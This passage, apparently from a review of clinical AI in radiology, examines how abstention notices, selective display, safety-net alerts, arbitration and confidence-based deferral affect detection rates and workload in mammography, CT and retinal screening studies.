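Raising the threshold so that the AI marks six of the ten cancers instead of nine turns a gain into a loss, even though every remaining mark is correct. When the AI marks *m* cancers, readers find 3.9 + 0.46*m*, which exceeds 7.1 only if *m* is at least seven.

The 85% is invented. The other two rates come from the Nottingham study, which measured them only on cancers the AI had missed. The example applies the unaided rate to all ten cancers, although those the AI marks are probably easier for people to find too. It also assumes that readers would still find 39% of unmarked cancers if the threshold were higher. Nobody has tested this, and readers who knew the software hid its weaker marks might search unmarked images more carefully.

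The "no opinion" row depends on two more assumptions. The first is that the system abstains on all four withheld cancers. But one of the four had no mark even at the lower threshold, and a system that gave it a very low score would probably present it as normal. Readers would then find 7.6 cancers instead of 7.9. The second is that readers who see "no opinion" read as well as they do without AI. Jabbour and colleagues tested a similar assumption with hospital clinicians.

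### Telling clinicians that the AI abstains

In this experiment, 259 clinicians treated simulated patients with acute respiratory failure, based on 45 real cases. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or none of them, so clinicians made three treatment decisions per case. Each clinician judged three cases without AI and then six with it. One group saw all the AI's predictions, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions likely to be wrong.

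The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. They hid all the wrong predictions, and a few correct ones to make the system imperfect. The results below are for decisions where the AI's prediction was usually wrong.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
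| Needed treatment missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Abstention removed the excess of unneeded treatments but did not reduce missed treatments. Overall accuracy was 55%, not significantly below the unaided 62%, but the increase in missed treatments was significant. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be the more dangerous error in acute respiratory failure.

Clinicians may have taken the notice to mean that the patient did not have the condition, although everyone in that group had first confirmed, in a compulsory question, that it did not mean this. Another possible reason is that the AI's remaining predictions drew attention to the other two diagnoses, which would not happen if the system abstained on the whole case. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), a wildlife conservation experiment, participants saw either all of the AI's output or none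 of it. According to Jabbour and colleagues, deferral did reduce the harm from inaccurate AI in that experiment.

No group had predictions hidden without a notice, so the experiment does not show whether telling participants that the AI has abstained is better or worse than leaving the space blank. Participants also always did the unaided cases first, so tiredness may have affected the later ones.

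Experience with decision-support software may limit the rise in missed treatments with abstention. The rate of missed treatments was 2 percentage points higher with abstention than without AI among the 78 clinicians who had used such software in practice, and 13 points higher among the other 181. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also included more physicians and older people.

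If a "no opinion" notice lowered cancer detection by 11 points, as in the table, readers in the ten-cancer example would find 60% of the cancers on which the AI abstained, and 7.5 cancers in total instead of 7.9. If the system also presented one of the four withheld cancers as normal, the total would fall to 7.3, barely more than readers find without AI. Respiratory failure and mammography are very different tasks, so this calculation shows only how much the benefit depends on how readers respond.

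### Showing output selectively

A department could show marks for one type of finding and hide them for another, depending on how well the software performs on each. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* shows why a single adjustment may not suit every disease. In that workflow, ophthalmologists did not review images that the AI had called negative, and sensitivity fell for both diabetic retinopathy and macular degeneration. A more cautious threshold recovered some of the lost sensitivity for diabetic retinopathy with little extra reviewing, but for macular degeneration it recovered little and added much more work.

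**By reader.** Wrong output misleads inexperienced readers most, but hiding more output from them could also withhold useful help, because the residents in the aneurysm study gained the most from correct marks. In the abstention experiment, withholding wrong predictions restored 13 of the 18 percentage points of accuracy that nurse practitioners and physician assistants had lost, but only 2 of the 10 that physicians had lost. These subgroup results are too uncertain to support a different display for each profession.

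The reader's doubt is another possible criterion. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* (Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues, 2026) studied four junior radiologists who recorded a judgement on each case, saw the AI output and could then revise their judgement. The study used 600 cases, 120 of them with cancer. The researchers later calculated what would have happened if the AI had decided the cases the radiologists called uncertain. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen case with cancer scores higher than one without.

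The AUC was 83.0% when radiologists read without AI, 84.0% when they had AI on every case, and 84.3% when the AI decided the uncertain cases. The last two figures are practically equal. In the third scenario, some confident readings had been revised after radiologists saw the AI output, so the study does not show how they would perform if the output were hidden whenever they were confident.

**By predicted benefit.** A system could also show its output only when it expects the reader to do better with it. Let *p* be the probability that the AI is right about a case, *g* the reader's gain in accuracy from seeing correct output, and *l* the loss from seeing wrong output. Showing the output helps if

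*pg* > (1 − *p*)*l*

In the earlier example, correct AI output raised the reader's average accuracy by 10 percentage points and wrong output lowered it by 50. With those figures, showing the output helps only if the AI has more than a five in six chance of being right. An AI that is right 90% of the time meets this threshold on average, but in a case where its chance of being right is only 70%, showing the output would lower the reader's expected accuracy by 8 points.

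This calculation requires well-calibrated probabilities and assumes that readers are as accurate when the output is hidden as they are without AI. If a notice of abstention lowered accuracy by 7 points, like the drop from 62% to 55% in the respiratory experiment, the net gain from hiding the output in the 70% case would be only 1 point.

### Methods that learn when to show advice

Developers can also train a system to give advice only when it is likely to help. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) tested one such method in a large experiment. People made better decisions with this selective advice than when advice was a fixed part of the process, and they responded to it more positively.

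*Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) describes a method that learns when to offer advice, taking into account which advice a person is likely to accept. It did best when people were poor at telling good advice from bad. When people always recognised good advice and lost nothing by considering it, offering advice every time worked better, because the method sometimes withheld useful advice.

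Medical studies of withholding AI output rely more on estimates. In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) recorded how 40 clinicians diagnosed knee ligament injuries on 200 MRI scans with and without AI. They identified a range of AI scores that was especially likely to mislead clinicians, and estimated that hiding AI diagnoses in that range would reduce automation bias by 41.7%. They did not test the effect of hiding these diagnoses on clinicians.

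In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) used one model, an "auditor", to predict when another model would be wrong or uncertain. They applied it to emergency department records from two US hospitals, where the tasks were to predict death or admission to intensive care, and to predict whether a patient would return within 30 days. When the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, combining the two with an auditor outperformed the clinicians alone. It also did not widen differences in error rates between groups of patients.

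One of the auditor's inputs was the clinician's own prediction, so a hospital using the same version would have to collect that judgement first. The researchers also simulated clinicians' responses to the AI, assuming that clinicians would change their minds only if the AI rated a patient as sicker than they did. The assumption is supported by some evidence from emergency care, but it rules out false reassurance, the main error in the Nottingham study. The simulation also could not test whether hiding a prediction changes how clinicians judge a case.

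Tests on radiologists may soon add to this evidence. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, Jesse Gommers and colleagues are using eye tracking to study how radiologists search when the AI's output is uncertain.

### Setting a threshold in a department

A department first has to find out which thresholds the software has and whether the department can change them. One threshold may determine which marks appear, such as the 10 used in Nottingham, and another may determine which examinations count as positive, such as the 40 used in the Swedish study. Raising only the second would leave weak marks visible on examinations labelled negative.

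The manufacturer's recommended threshold is a starting point. In *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, the AI alone detected 88.7% of 318 breasts with cancer at the recommended threshold of 10. At 4.5, where its specificity matched human readers', it detected 92.1% and missed 25 breasts instead of 36. Under the assumptions of the ten-cancer example, marking those 11 extra breasts would lead readers to find cancer in about five more breasts.

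Setting the AI's threshold to match human readers works only if those readers worked under conditions similar to those in which the AI will be used. Radiologists in the Swedish study had a specificity of 67% on a test set with a high proportion of cancers, compared with 98% in routine screening. A threshold matched to 67% specificity would produce far too many marks in a screening programme.

The same threshold can also flag different shares of examinations on different machines. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports that a cutoff of 23 flagged 5.0% of examinations from one manufacturer's devices and 23.5% from another's. Setting a separate threshold for each device reduced the number of flagged examinations by nearly a third. A department with several types of machine should check the results for each type.

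Designers also have to decide what the interface shows when no region reaches the threshold. A message such as "no region scored 10 or more" would be more informative than a blank image or the word "normal", but reader studies would be needed to show whether it makes people search more carefully.

To compare thresholds, the department can run the software on past examinations with confirmed outcomes, including cancers that were diagnosed after a negative screening. It can then count how many cancers and how many healthy women the software would mark at each threshold. In the invented example of 10,000 women, showing the weak marks would add 18 marked cancers and 1,988 false marks. If marking a cancer raises the chance that a reader finds it from 39% to 85%, readers would find about eight more cancers, with about 240 added false marks for each.

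The value of that exchange depends mainly on how many of the 240 women the readers would then recall. The department can find out by having its own readers interpret a sample of cases at both thresholds. The test would also show whether readers who see so many false marks begin to dismiss correct ones and so find fewer than eight extra cancers.

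## AI checks after the clinician's read

In a read-first workflow, the software shows its result on every case after the reader records a judgement. A system can instead show its result only when it differs from the reader's finished reading. Readers then never see most of the output, and a wrong result cannot influence their first judgement of a case.

These checks have found cancers, brain haemorrhages and blood clots that radiologists had missed, but they also produce false alarms. In one large study, arbitrators overruled the AI's flags about as often for women with hard-to-see cancers as for healthy women.

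### Three kinds of check

A safety-net alert, like the one in the German screening study, appears while the reader still has the case open. The reader first assesses the case without AI marks. The software shows the alert only if the reader enters a normal result (BI-RADS 1 or 2 in breast screening) and the AI's score is above a high threshold. The reader then looks again at the outlined region and either changes the result or rejects the alert.

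With independent AI reading, the AI and a human reader each classify the case without access to the other's result. If the results agree, they stand. If they differ, an arbitrator (one person or a small panel) sees both and decides. The AI can replace one of two human readers, or add a result after both have finished.

Post-report review starts after the radiologist has signed the report. *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software for intracranial haemorrhage* describes the procedure for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans:

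1. Language software sorts the signed reports into those that mention a haemorrhage and those that do not.
2. The AI analyses the scans with negative reports.
3. A neuroradiologist looks at the scans on which the AI found a haemorrhage, and decides which ones really show one.
4. The researchers check those patients' medical records for any harm that followed.

The three checks differ in how soon they can correct an error. A safety-net alert lets the reader reconsider within seconds, and arbitration happens before the patient gets a result. Post-report review may come too late to change treatment unless the department runs it within hours.

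### The German screening study

PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, combined a safety-net alert with a "normal" tag in the worklist. It ran at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023, with 119 radiologists and no random assignment. For each examination, radiologists chose between their usual software and a viewer from the company Vara that displayed AI results. An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers reported it in that viewer. This group had 260,739 women, and the control group had 201,079. In 152,970 of the AI-group examinations, only one reader used the viewer.

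One AI model tagged about 60% of the examinations as normal, and another flagged the most suspicious 1.5% for possible alerts. Radiologists read the rest without AI output.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, detection was 17.6% higher in the AI group (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and recalls were 2.5% lower (−6.5% to +1.7%).

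The adjustment was necessary because radiologists could see the normal tag before they chose a viewer. Some read the tagged examinations in Vara's viewer, which had a separate tab for reading them quickly, and then switched to their usual software for the rest. The usual software often had better zoom, and consensus conferences ran more smoothly when all the readers used the same viewer. This habit left a higher share of cancers in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues calculate that a difference in uptake as small as 61.7% against 66.8% could create a false gap of 13.6% in detection. They therefore replaced their planned analysis with one that accounted for the AI prediction and for which radiologists had read each examination.

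The adjustment also turned a higher recall rate in the AI group into a slightly lower one. The radiologists' preference for tagged examinations can't explain this, because it should have made the unadjusted recall rate in the AI group too low. A more likely reason is that the radiologists who used the viewer most tended to recall more women anyway. The finding that AI did not increase recalls therefore depends on how well the model corrected for differences between radiologists. Eisemann and colleagues also tested their method on a placebo intervention that should have had no effect on detection. The estimated effect was close to zero (0.8%), but its confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the test could have missed a fairly large remaining bias.

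More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. The rate for invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2, a difference that chance could explain. Some of these early cancers would never have become invasive, so finding them can lead to unnecessary treatment. Vara funded the study and helped design it, interpret the data and write the paper.

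### What the alerts found

The table follows the safety net in the AI group from the AI's score to the diagnosis.

| Stage | Examinations | Examinations per cancer found |
|---|---|---|
| AI score above the alert threshold | 3,959 | 19 |
| Alert shown | 2,233 | 11 |
| Alert accepted | 1,077 | 5 |
| Woman recalled | 541 | 2.7 |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 | 1 |

Alerts appeared in 0.9% of examinations, and about one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. Of the women recalled after an accepted alert, 38% had cancer, and the other 337 had further tests without a cancer diagnosis. Among all the women recalled in the AI group, 14.5% had cancer. In one case, both readers judged a mammogram normal or benign, then changed their assessment to suspicious after an alert pointed to distorted tissue. The woman had an invasive cancer that measured 9 mm before treatment.

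Alerts also take time. Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on safety-net examinations and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. If the alerts caused the whole difference, the 2,233 alerts added about 43 hours of reading, or 13 minutes per cancer, not counting consensus conferences and further tests.

Without the alerts, the programme would probably have missed most of these 204 cancers. The alerts led to the detection of 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women, close to the adjusted difference of 1.0 between the groups. Eisemann and colleagues write that the programme would have missed all 204, but this is probably too strong, because the other reader may already have called some of the examinations suspicious, which would have sent them to a consensus conference anyway.

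Readers rejected 1,156 alerts, slightly more than half. These rejections may have spared healthy women a recall or left cancers undetected. The researchers plan to find out by following the women for two to three years.

### Why the normal tag is different

The safety-net alert appears too late to anchor the first reading, but the normal tag is visible from the start and can make radiologists less suspicious and shorten their search. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with the tag, about half as long as on those with neither a tag nor an alert. The tag is nearly always right, so faster reading makes sense, but it leaves less time to notice a wrong tag.

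PRAIM offers a rough test of whether the tag caused readers to miss cancers, because the software also scored the control examinations. Radiologists in the control group found 25 cancers among the 107,164 examinations that the software scored as normal, or 23 per 100,000. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 among 154,891 such examinations, or 13 per 100,000. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36.

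False reassurance could explain the 16 missing cancers, but the difference is barely larger than chance would produce. Readers may also have moved suspicious-looking tagged examinations to their usual software, which would have shifted cancers to the control group. Even if false reassurance explains the whole gap, the loss would be far smaller than the number of cancers diagnosed after alerts. The tag didn't clearly reduce recalls. Among examinations that scored as normal, the unadjusted recall rate was 12 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 11 in the control group.

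If a hospital uses both the normal tag and the alert, examinations that may trigger an alert appear without a tag, so the reader already knows that the AI did not find them clearly harmless. In the AI group, radiologists found about 16 cancers per 1,000 untagged examinations, compared with 6.4 per 1,000 overall, so a missing tag could make a reader more suspicious before any alert appears. To keep the first reading fully independent, the hospital would have to use the alert without the tag.

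### An additional opinion after double reading

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports the GEMINI study in Aberdeen, Scotland, which added an AI opinion after the ordinary reading. Two people read each mammogram, and a third settled any disagreement. Two or three senior readers then reviewed the examinations that only the AI had flagged for recall, with up to three areas outlined by the AI on each view.

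Among 10,889 women, ordinary reading found 106 cancers. The AI sent another 1,345 examinations to the senior readers, who recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. Seven of these cancers were invasive. Four of the 11 women had already been through ordinary arbitration by human readers without AI, which had not found their cancers.

The senior readers reviewed 122 examinations for each cancer they found, compared with 11 alerts per cancer in Germany. One reason is that the AI in GEMINI had a much lower threshold and marked 14.6% of the women for recall. The other is that at least two people had already read each mammogram, while a German alert could appear after one reader's decision. A stricter threshold would have sent 896 examinations to the senior readers, leading to 45 recalls and 10 cancers. The lower threshold added 449 reviews and 10 recalls to find one more cancer.

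Most reviews (63%) took 30 seconds or less. Based on the midpoint of each reported time range, the reviews took about 12 hours in total, or a little over an hour per cancer found, with two or three senior readers present. In more than half of the examinations they dismissed, the senior readers saw no notable change from an earlier mammogram, a comparison the AI could not make. Three of the 11 cancers were found in reviews of 30 seconds or less, so a quick decision was not necessarily careless. The researchers do not yet have the three-year follow-up that would show how many cancers the senior readers dismissed.

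On its own, the additional reading increased recalls by 11.3% and human reads by 6%. The researchers simulated 16 other workflows. In the main one, the AI also replaced the second reader whenever it and the first reader both decided against recall. This would have kept the gain of 11 detected cancers, reduced recalls by 0.8% and cut human reads by up to 31%.

Many women's examinations went unchecked. The software excluded 1,260 examinations as unsuitable, and a computer fault stopped it from receiving the images of another 4,992 women.

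### How often arbitrators dismiss correct flags

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* compared ordinary double reading with a workflow in which Google's AI replaced the second reader. Twenty-two readers working in pairs arbitrated 8,732 cases from two London screening centres. More than three years of follow-up data showed which women later developed cancer.

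Arbitration removed most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early. Before arbitration, either the AI or the first human reader had flagged 32% of the cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, compared with 15% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 9% and 6%. For cancers found at the next round, the share flagged fell from 34% to 8% with the AI and from 13% to 5.5% with two human readers.

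The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women with cancer. Ordinary screening had found 13 of these cancers and missed the other 80, of which 28 surfaced between rounds and 52 appeared at the next round. Based on the published percentages, the AI had flagged about 105 of the women whose cancers screening missed, so the arbitrators dismissed about 76% of these correct flags. They dismissed the AI's false flags at nearly the same rate, 74% (2,307 of 3,124).

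The arbitrators were not always to blame. The researchers knew the location of the cancer in 84 of the 93 women. In 36 of those 84, the AI had marked somewhere other than the cancer, so an arbitrator who found nothing in the outlined region was correct about that region. In another 20, the AI had marked both the cancer and other places. It had marked the cancer alone in only 24. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, which may have reassured the arbitrators if they saw no change.

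The researchers suggest that the AI should analyse earlier images, show fewer false marks, and give the type of finding and a confidence score for each region. These changes could help arbitrators recognise correct flags, but they could also make false flags more persuasive, as in the experiments with boxes and written reasons.

A simulation can miss this problem because its results depend on assumptions about what arbitrators would do. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested the same version of Google's AI and estimated that replacing the second reader with it would raise cancer detection by 17.7%. With human arbitrators in the London study, detection rose only from 7.6 to 7.8 per 1,000 women, a difference that could be due to chance. The women and screening centres differed, so arbitration may not explain the whole discrepancy.

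Replacing a reader with AI also creates more disagreements to settle. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the London centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and by 22% at the one that arbitrated every proposed recall. In *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, a study of 275,900 mammograms, the share of cases needing arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3%. The London researchers still estimated that total reading time would fall by 36% and 44% at their two centres, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading.

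The order of the readings may matter too. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared AI and human first readers, with a human second reader making the final decision. The AI and human first readers had similar sensitivity (83.6% and 84.3%), but final sensitivity was 85.2% when the AI read first and 90.7% when a human did. The AI also made more false recalls than the human first readers, which may have led the second readers to trust it less.

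### Searching signed reports for missed findings

The number of real misses among the discrepancies varies widely between studies of post-report review. The table shows five examples.

| Examination and finding | Reports | Discrepancies | Confirmed misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, several findings | 25,104 | 5,289 | 47 |
| Head CT, haemorrhage | 4,946 | 162 | 29 |
| CT for suspected pulmonary embolism | 3,316 | 95 | 60 |
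| Cardiac CT, pulmonary embolism | 1,534 | 17 | 10 |
| Chest CT, lung nodules | 650 | 546 | At most 2 |

The chest X-ray figures come from *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, in which a radiologist from outside the two hospitals reviewed the discrepancies. Only one in 113 discrepancies was a clinically relevant miss. Some false alarms arose because the AI had found something that the report covered only in general terms, such as "known extensive disease". The radiologist reviewed all 5,289 cases in less than five hours, about three seconds each, because most were obvious false alarms. That is about six minutes per relevant miss, which is little time if such fast reviewing did not overlook further misses.

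The haemorrhage figures come from *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies*. The AI found 29 haemorrhages that were missing from the reports and missed 33 that the reports included, so the two together found more than either alone. Of the haemorrhages missing from the reports, 85% were on scans from outside regular working hours, so a department with limited reviewing time could start with those scans.

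AI checks worked best for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. In *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, the AI found 60 emboli that radiologists had not reported and raised only two false alarms. Two of the 60 were in the large central arteries, 12 in medium-sized branches and 46 in smaller ones. Most of the other disagreements between the AI and the radiologists' reports were emboli that the AI had missed.

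Radiologists can also miss emboli when they are looking for something else. *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli in cardiac CT angiography* found that the original reports missed 10 of 22. The language software wrongly classed another two reports as negative, which led to unnecessary reviews. The opposite error would be worse, because a report wrongly classed as positive would never reach the reviewer. *Contribution of an Artificial Intelligence Tool* cites a larger study of 11,913 CT scans in which AI found 49 incidental emboli that radiologists had missed, 38% of the total.

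*AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* shows how flagging too many scans can make a review almost useless. The researchers counted any difference in the number, size or location of nodules as a discrepancy, so 84% of the scans needed another look. The reviewing radiologist agreed with the original report in all but two of those scans. A narrower rule, such as flagging only large nodules absent from the report, would produce far fewer reviews.

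The share of AI flags that reviewers confirm varies by type of finding, even within one hospital. In *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists*, a study at one NHS trust, reviewers confirmed 46% of the flags for emphysema and 43% of those for a widened aorta, but 11.5% for pulmonary embolism, 9.2% for lung nodules and 5.6% for rib fractures. A department could use such figures to decide which findings to include in the AI check.

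### Errors that both sides make

A check based on disagreement can't correct a mistake that the radiologist and the AI both make. If both call a diseased case normal, no alert appears and no reviewer sees the case. A study that reviews only the discrepancies also leaves out these cases, so it may overstate the accuracy of both.

In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026) measured how often human readers could correct an AI's errors. They used 6,904 photographs of the back of the eye, which three retina specialists had labelled without seeing any AI output. In their simulated workflow, the AI and one specialist gave independent opinions, and a second specialist's label settled disagreements. This is a majority vote, so the final decision corrected an AI error only if both specialists were right.

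| Disease | AI false positives corrected | AI false negatives corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Macular degeneration | 64–94% | 3–30% |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 90–97% | 46–54% |
| Retinal vein occlusion | 99.6–100% | 0 or 1 of 2 |

The ranges cover the three possible pairs of specialists. The pairs corrected most false positives, because the specialists rarely saw disease where there was none, but they were much worse at correcting false negatives. A majority of the three specialists recognised 97% of all diabetic retinopathy, but a pair of them agreed on only about half of the cases the AI had missed. Evidently, the photographs that were difficult for the AI were often difficult for people too.

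The workflow was about as accurate as human double reading for diabetic retinopathy and vein occlusion, and needed about half as many human reads. For macular degeneration, sensitivity ranged from 84% to 95% depending on the pair, compared with 84.5% for human double reading. The two pairs that did better both included the specialist who diagnosed the disease most readily. When readers diagnosed it less readily, arbitration more often overturned the AI's correct flags.

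Real arbitrators might also do worse than these figures suggest, because seeing the AI's opinion could sway them. To limit this influence, Baek and colleagues recommend a read-first workflow. Two of the four researchers work for VUNO, which makes the software.

The number of missed cases that a check recovers depends on two probabilities. If *f* is the chance that the AI flags a case the readers have missed, and *k* is the chance that the reviewer accepts a correct flag, then

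share of misses recovered = *f* × *k*

In the London study, the AI flagged about 28% of the cancers that screening had originally missed (*f*), and the arbitrators accepted about 24% of those flags (*k*), so the flags recovered less than 7% of the missed cancers. Accepting every correct flag would have recovered only 28%, and some of the cancers the AI didn't flag were probably not yet visible.

Safety-net alerts and additional readings like GEMINI's also apply only to cases read as normal, so they can't prevent an unnecessary recall that the reader has already proposed. An AI that replaces a reader can trigger a review of either a normal result or a proposed recall, if the centre arbitrates every disagreement.

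### Do readers take less care when they expect a check?

A reader who knows that an alert will flag serious oversights may search less thoroughly. This would be a form of automation bias, even though the reader has not yet seen the AI's output for the case. It would do the most harm in cases that the AI also misses, because no alert would appear. It could also make an alert system look better than it is, because a cancer that the reader carelessly missed and the alert then caught would count as a success.

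None of these studies measured whether the AI check makes readers less careful. In GEMINI, ordinary reading found 9.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 8.0 in an earlier study at the same centre, and the recall rate fell from 5.0% to 4.5%, so there was no sign that readers had become less careful. But the researchers note that screening delays during the pandemic may have raised the number of cancers, and that readers may have tried harder because they knew about the study. The study also lasted only about seven months, which is too short to show how readers behave once they are used to the check.

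PRAIM could test more directly whether the safety net makes readers less careful. Readers in its AI group called 2,233 (56%) of the 3,959 most suspicious examinations normal before they saw the alert. The control group had 3,140 examinations with similarly high scores, but Eisemann and colleagues do not report how many of these were called normal. A clearly smaller share would suggest that the safety net had made readers in the AI group less careful, although the radiologists' choice of viewer would complicate the comparison.

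The GEMINI results show how much carelessness would cancel the benefit. Ordinary reading found 106 cancers, and the additional reading found 11 more. If the ordinary readers began to miss one in ten of the 106, and the check recovered none of them, the gain would disappear. If the check recovered half of the new misses, the readers could miss about one in five before the programme found fewer cancers than it would without AI. A decline of that size would be hard to notice from day to day, especially while the alerts continued to find cancers.

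## Dividing cases between AI and human readers by confidence

When AI checks a clinician's reading afterward, a person still has to read every case. Under deferral, the AI instead decides the cases where it is confident and passes the rest to a human reader, who does not see its output. Nobody reviews the cases the AI decides, so its confident mistakes enter the report uncorrected.

In simulations, dividing mammograms this way has matched or slightly improved on human reading while removing between a third and two-thirds of the work. Most of these studies applied a rule to cases that clinicians had already read, so they don't show how clinicians read when they receive only the cases the AI could not settle.

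### The rule

A simple deferral system works in four steps:

1. The AI gives each case a score between 0 and 1 for how likely disease is.
2. The software compares the score with a lower and an upper threshold.
3. Below the lower threshold, the AI reports the case as normal. Above the upper one, it calls the case positive.
4. If the score lies between the two, a human reads the case without seeing the AI result.

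If *m* is the score and θ₁ and θ₂ are the thresholds, the AI passes on every case with θ₁ ≤ *m* ≤ θ₂.

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* used this rule to separate wildlife photographs containing an animal from empty ones. The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds on past images and chose the pair with the best combined accuracy, while limiting how many images people would have to check. The AI alone was right on 97.2% of images and individual people on 96.1%. A perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached 99.4%, because the AI and the people often made mistakes on different images.

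### Working out the overall error

If the AI decides a share *a* of the cases, then

overall error = *a* × (AI's error rate in its cases) + (1 − *a*) × (readers' error rate in theirs)

An AI that is less accurate than human readers on average can still lower the overall error if it is more accurate than they are on the cases assigned to it.

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested an AI on 82,851 German mammography examinations from two screening sites that had contributed no training data. On its own, the AI had a sensitivity of 84.6% and a specificity of 91.3%, below the average radiologist's 87.2% and 93.4%. The researchers then kept only the AI's confident classifications and used the radiologists' original decisions for the rest. Sensitivity rose to 89.8% and specificity to 94.3%, and the AI handled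 63% of the normal examinations.

The table applies the formula to these results. Leibig and colleagues published the overall rates, and the other figures are estimates based on two assumptions. The first is that the thresholds performed as they had on the data used to set them, with 3% of cancers scoring below the lower threshold and 2% of healthy women scoring above the upper one. The second is that cancer was as common in the readers' cases as in the whole group, which Leibig and colleagues describe as roughly true.

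| | Healthy women called suspicious | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of cases | 65% | 65% |
| AI's error rate in its share | 3.1% | 4.6% |
| Readers' error rate in the other 35% | 10.6% | 20.6% |
| Overall error | 5.7% | 10.2% |
| One radiologist reading every case | 6.6% | 12.8% |

For missed cancers, the calculation is 0.65 × 4.6% + 0.35 × 20.6% = 10.2%. The readers' error rates look poor because the AI left them the difficult cases. They made the same decisions on those cases as in routine screening, so the whole improvement came from the AI's share. Of every 100 cancers in the full group, the AI missed about 3 in its share, and one radiologist would have missed between 5 and 6 in that same share.

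The study included only cancers that screening had found, so these sensitivities are relative to double reading, and the study can't be used to tell whether deferral would lead to more or fewer interval cancers. It also treated the AI's confident classifications as final. Vara, the company that makes the system and funded the study, planned instead to show them to radiologists as prefilled normal reports and safety-net alerts, a design that the German PRAIM study later tested.

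The share of reading time saved is also smaller than the share of examinations removed. If the examinations that the AI removes would have taken half as long to read as the others, removing 63% of all examinations saves about 46% of the reading time.

### Other ways to decide who reads

A fixed pair of thresholds does not account for how good the human readers are. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that does, called CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow). CoDoC learns when to rely on an AI's opinion and when to rely on the ordinary clinical workflow, so training such a system requires past cases with an AI score, the clinicians' decision and a reliable diagnosis.

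Compared with British double reading and arbitration, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% at the same rate of missed cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. It also did better than clinicians alone or AI alone in tuberculosis screening. Google DeepMind (2023), which developed CoDoC with Google Research, describes the setting as hypothetical. A rule learned from one group of clinicians may also work poorly for another, because a hospital with weaker readers should let the AI decide more cases than one with stronger readers.

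In *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident*, Sarah Verboom and colleagues (2025) used an AI model that estimated the probability of malignancy for each screening examination and how uncertain that probability was. If the AI was certain, it decided alone whether to recall the woman. Otherwise, two radiologists read the examination. According to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, the study used 41,469 Dutch screening examinations from 2003 to 2018 and a model from ScreenPoint Medical.

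The best of the uncertainty measures they tried was the entropy of the probability for the most suspicious region. For a probability *p*,

entropy = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Entropy is 1 when *p* is 50% and falls towards 0 as *p* approaches 0 or 100%. When *p* is 1%, for example, entropy is 0.08. With this measure, the strategy detected 6.6 cancers and recalled 23.7 women per 1,000 examinations, similar to double reading, according to Healthcare in Europe. HealthManagement reports that radiologists still had to read 61.9% of the examinations.

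When the AI in this design is confident but wrong, a missed cancer is more dangerous than an unnecessary recall. Clinicians examine recalled women and can discover the mistake, but no one looks at the images of a woman whose cancer the AI calls normal. Verboom and colleagues nevertheless suggest letting the AI decide alone only when the probability of malignancy is low and the certainty high, according to the medical news site AJMC. Radiologists would then confirm every recall, but they would still not see the cancers that the AI confidently called normal. One of the researchers said in an RSNA press release that AI might eventually send some women home without a radiologist's reading, but that "we're not there yet".

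### Normal chest radiographs

For chest radiographs, researchers have mostly studied a one-sided version of deferral, in which the AI reports the radiographs it classifies as normal with high confidence and radiologists read the rest. How many radiographs radiologists no longer have to read depends on how many abnormal ones a hospital is willing to let the AI miss.

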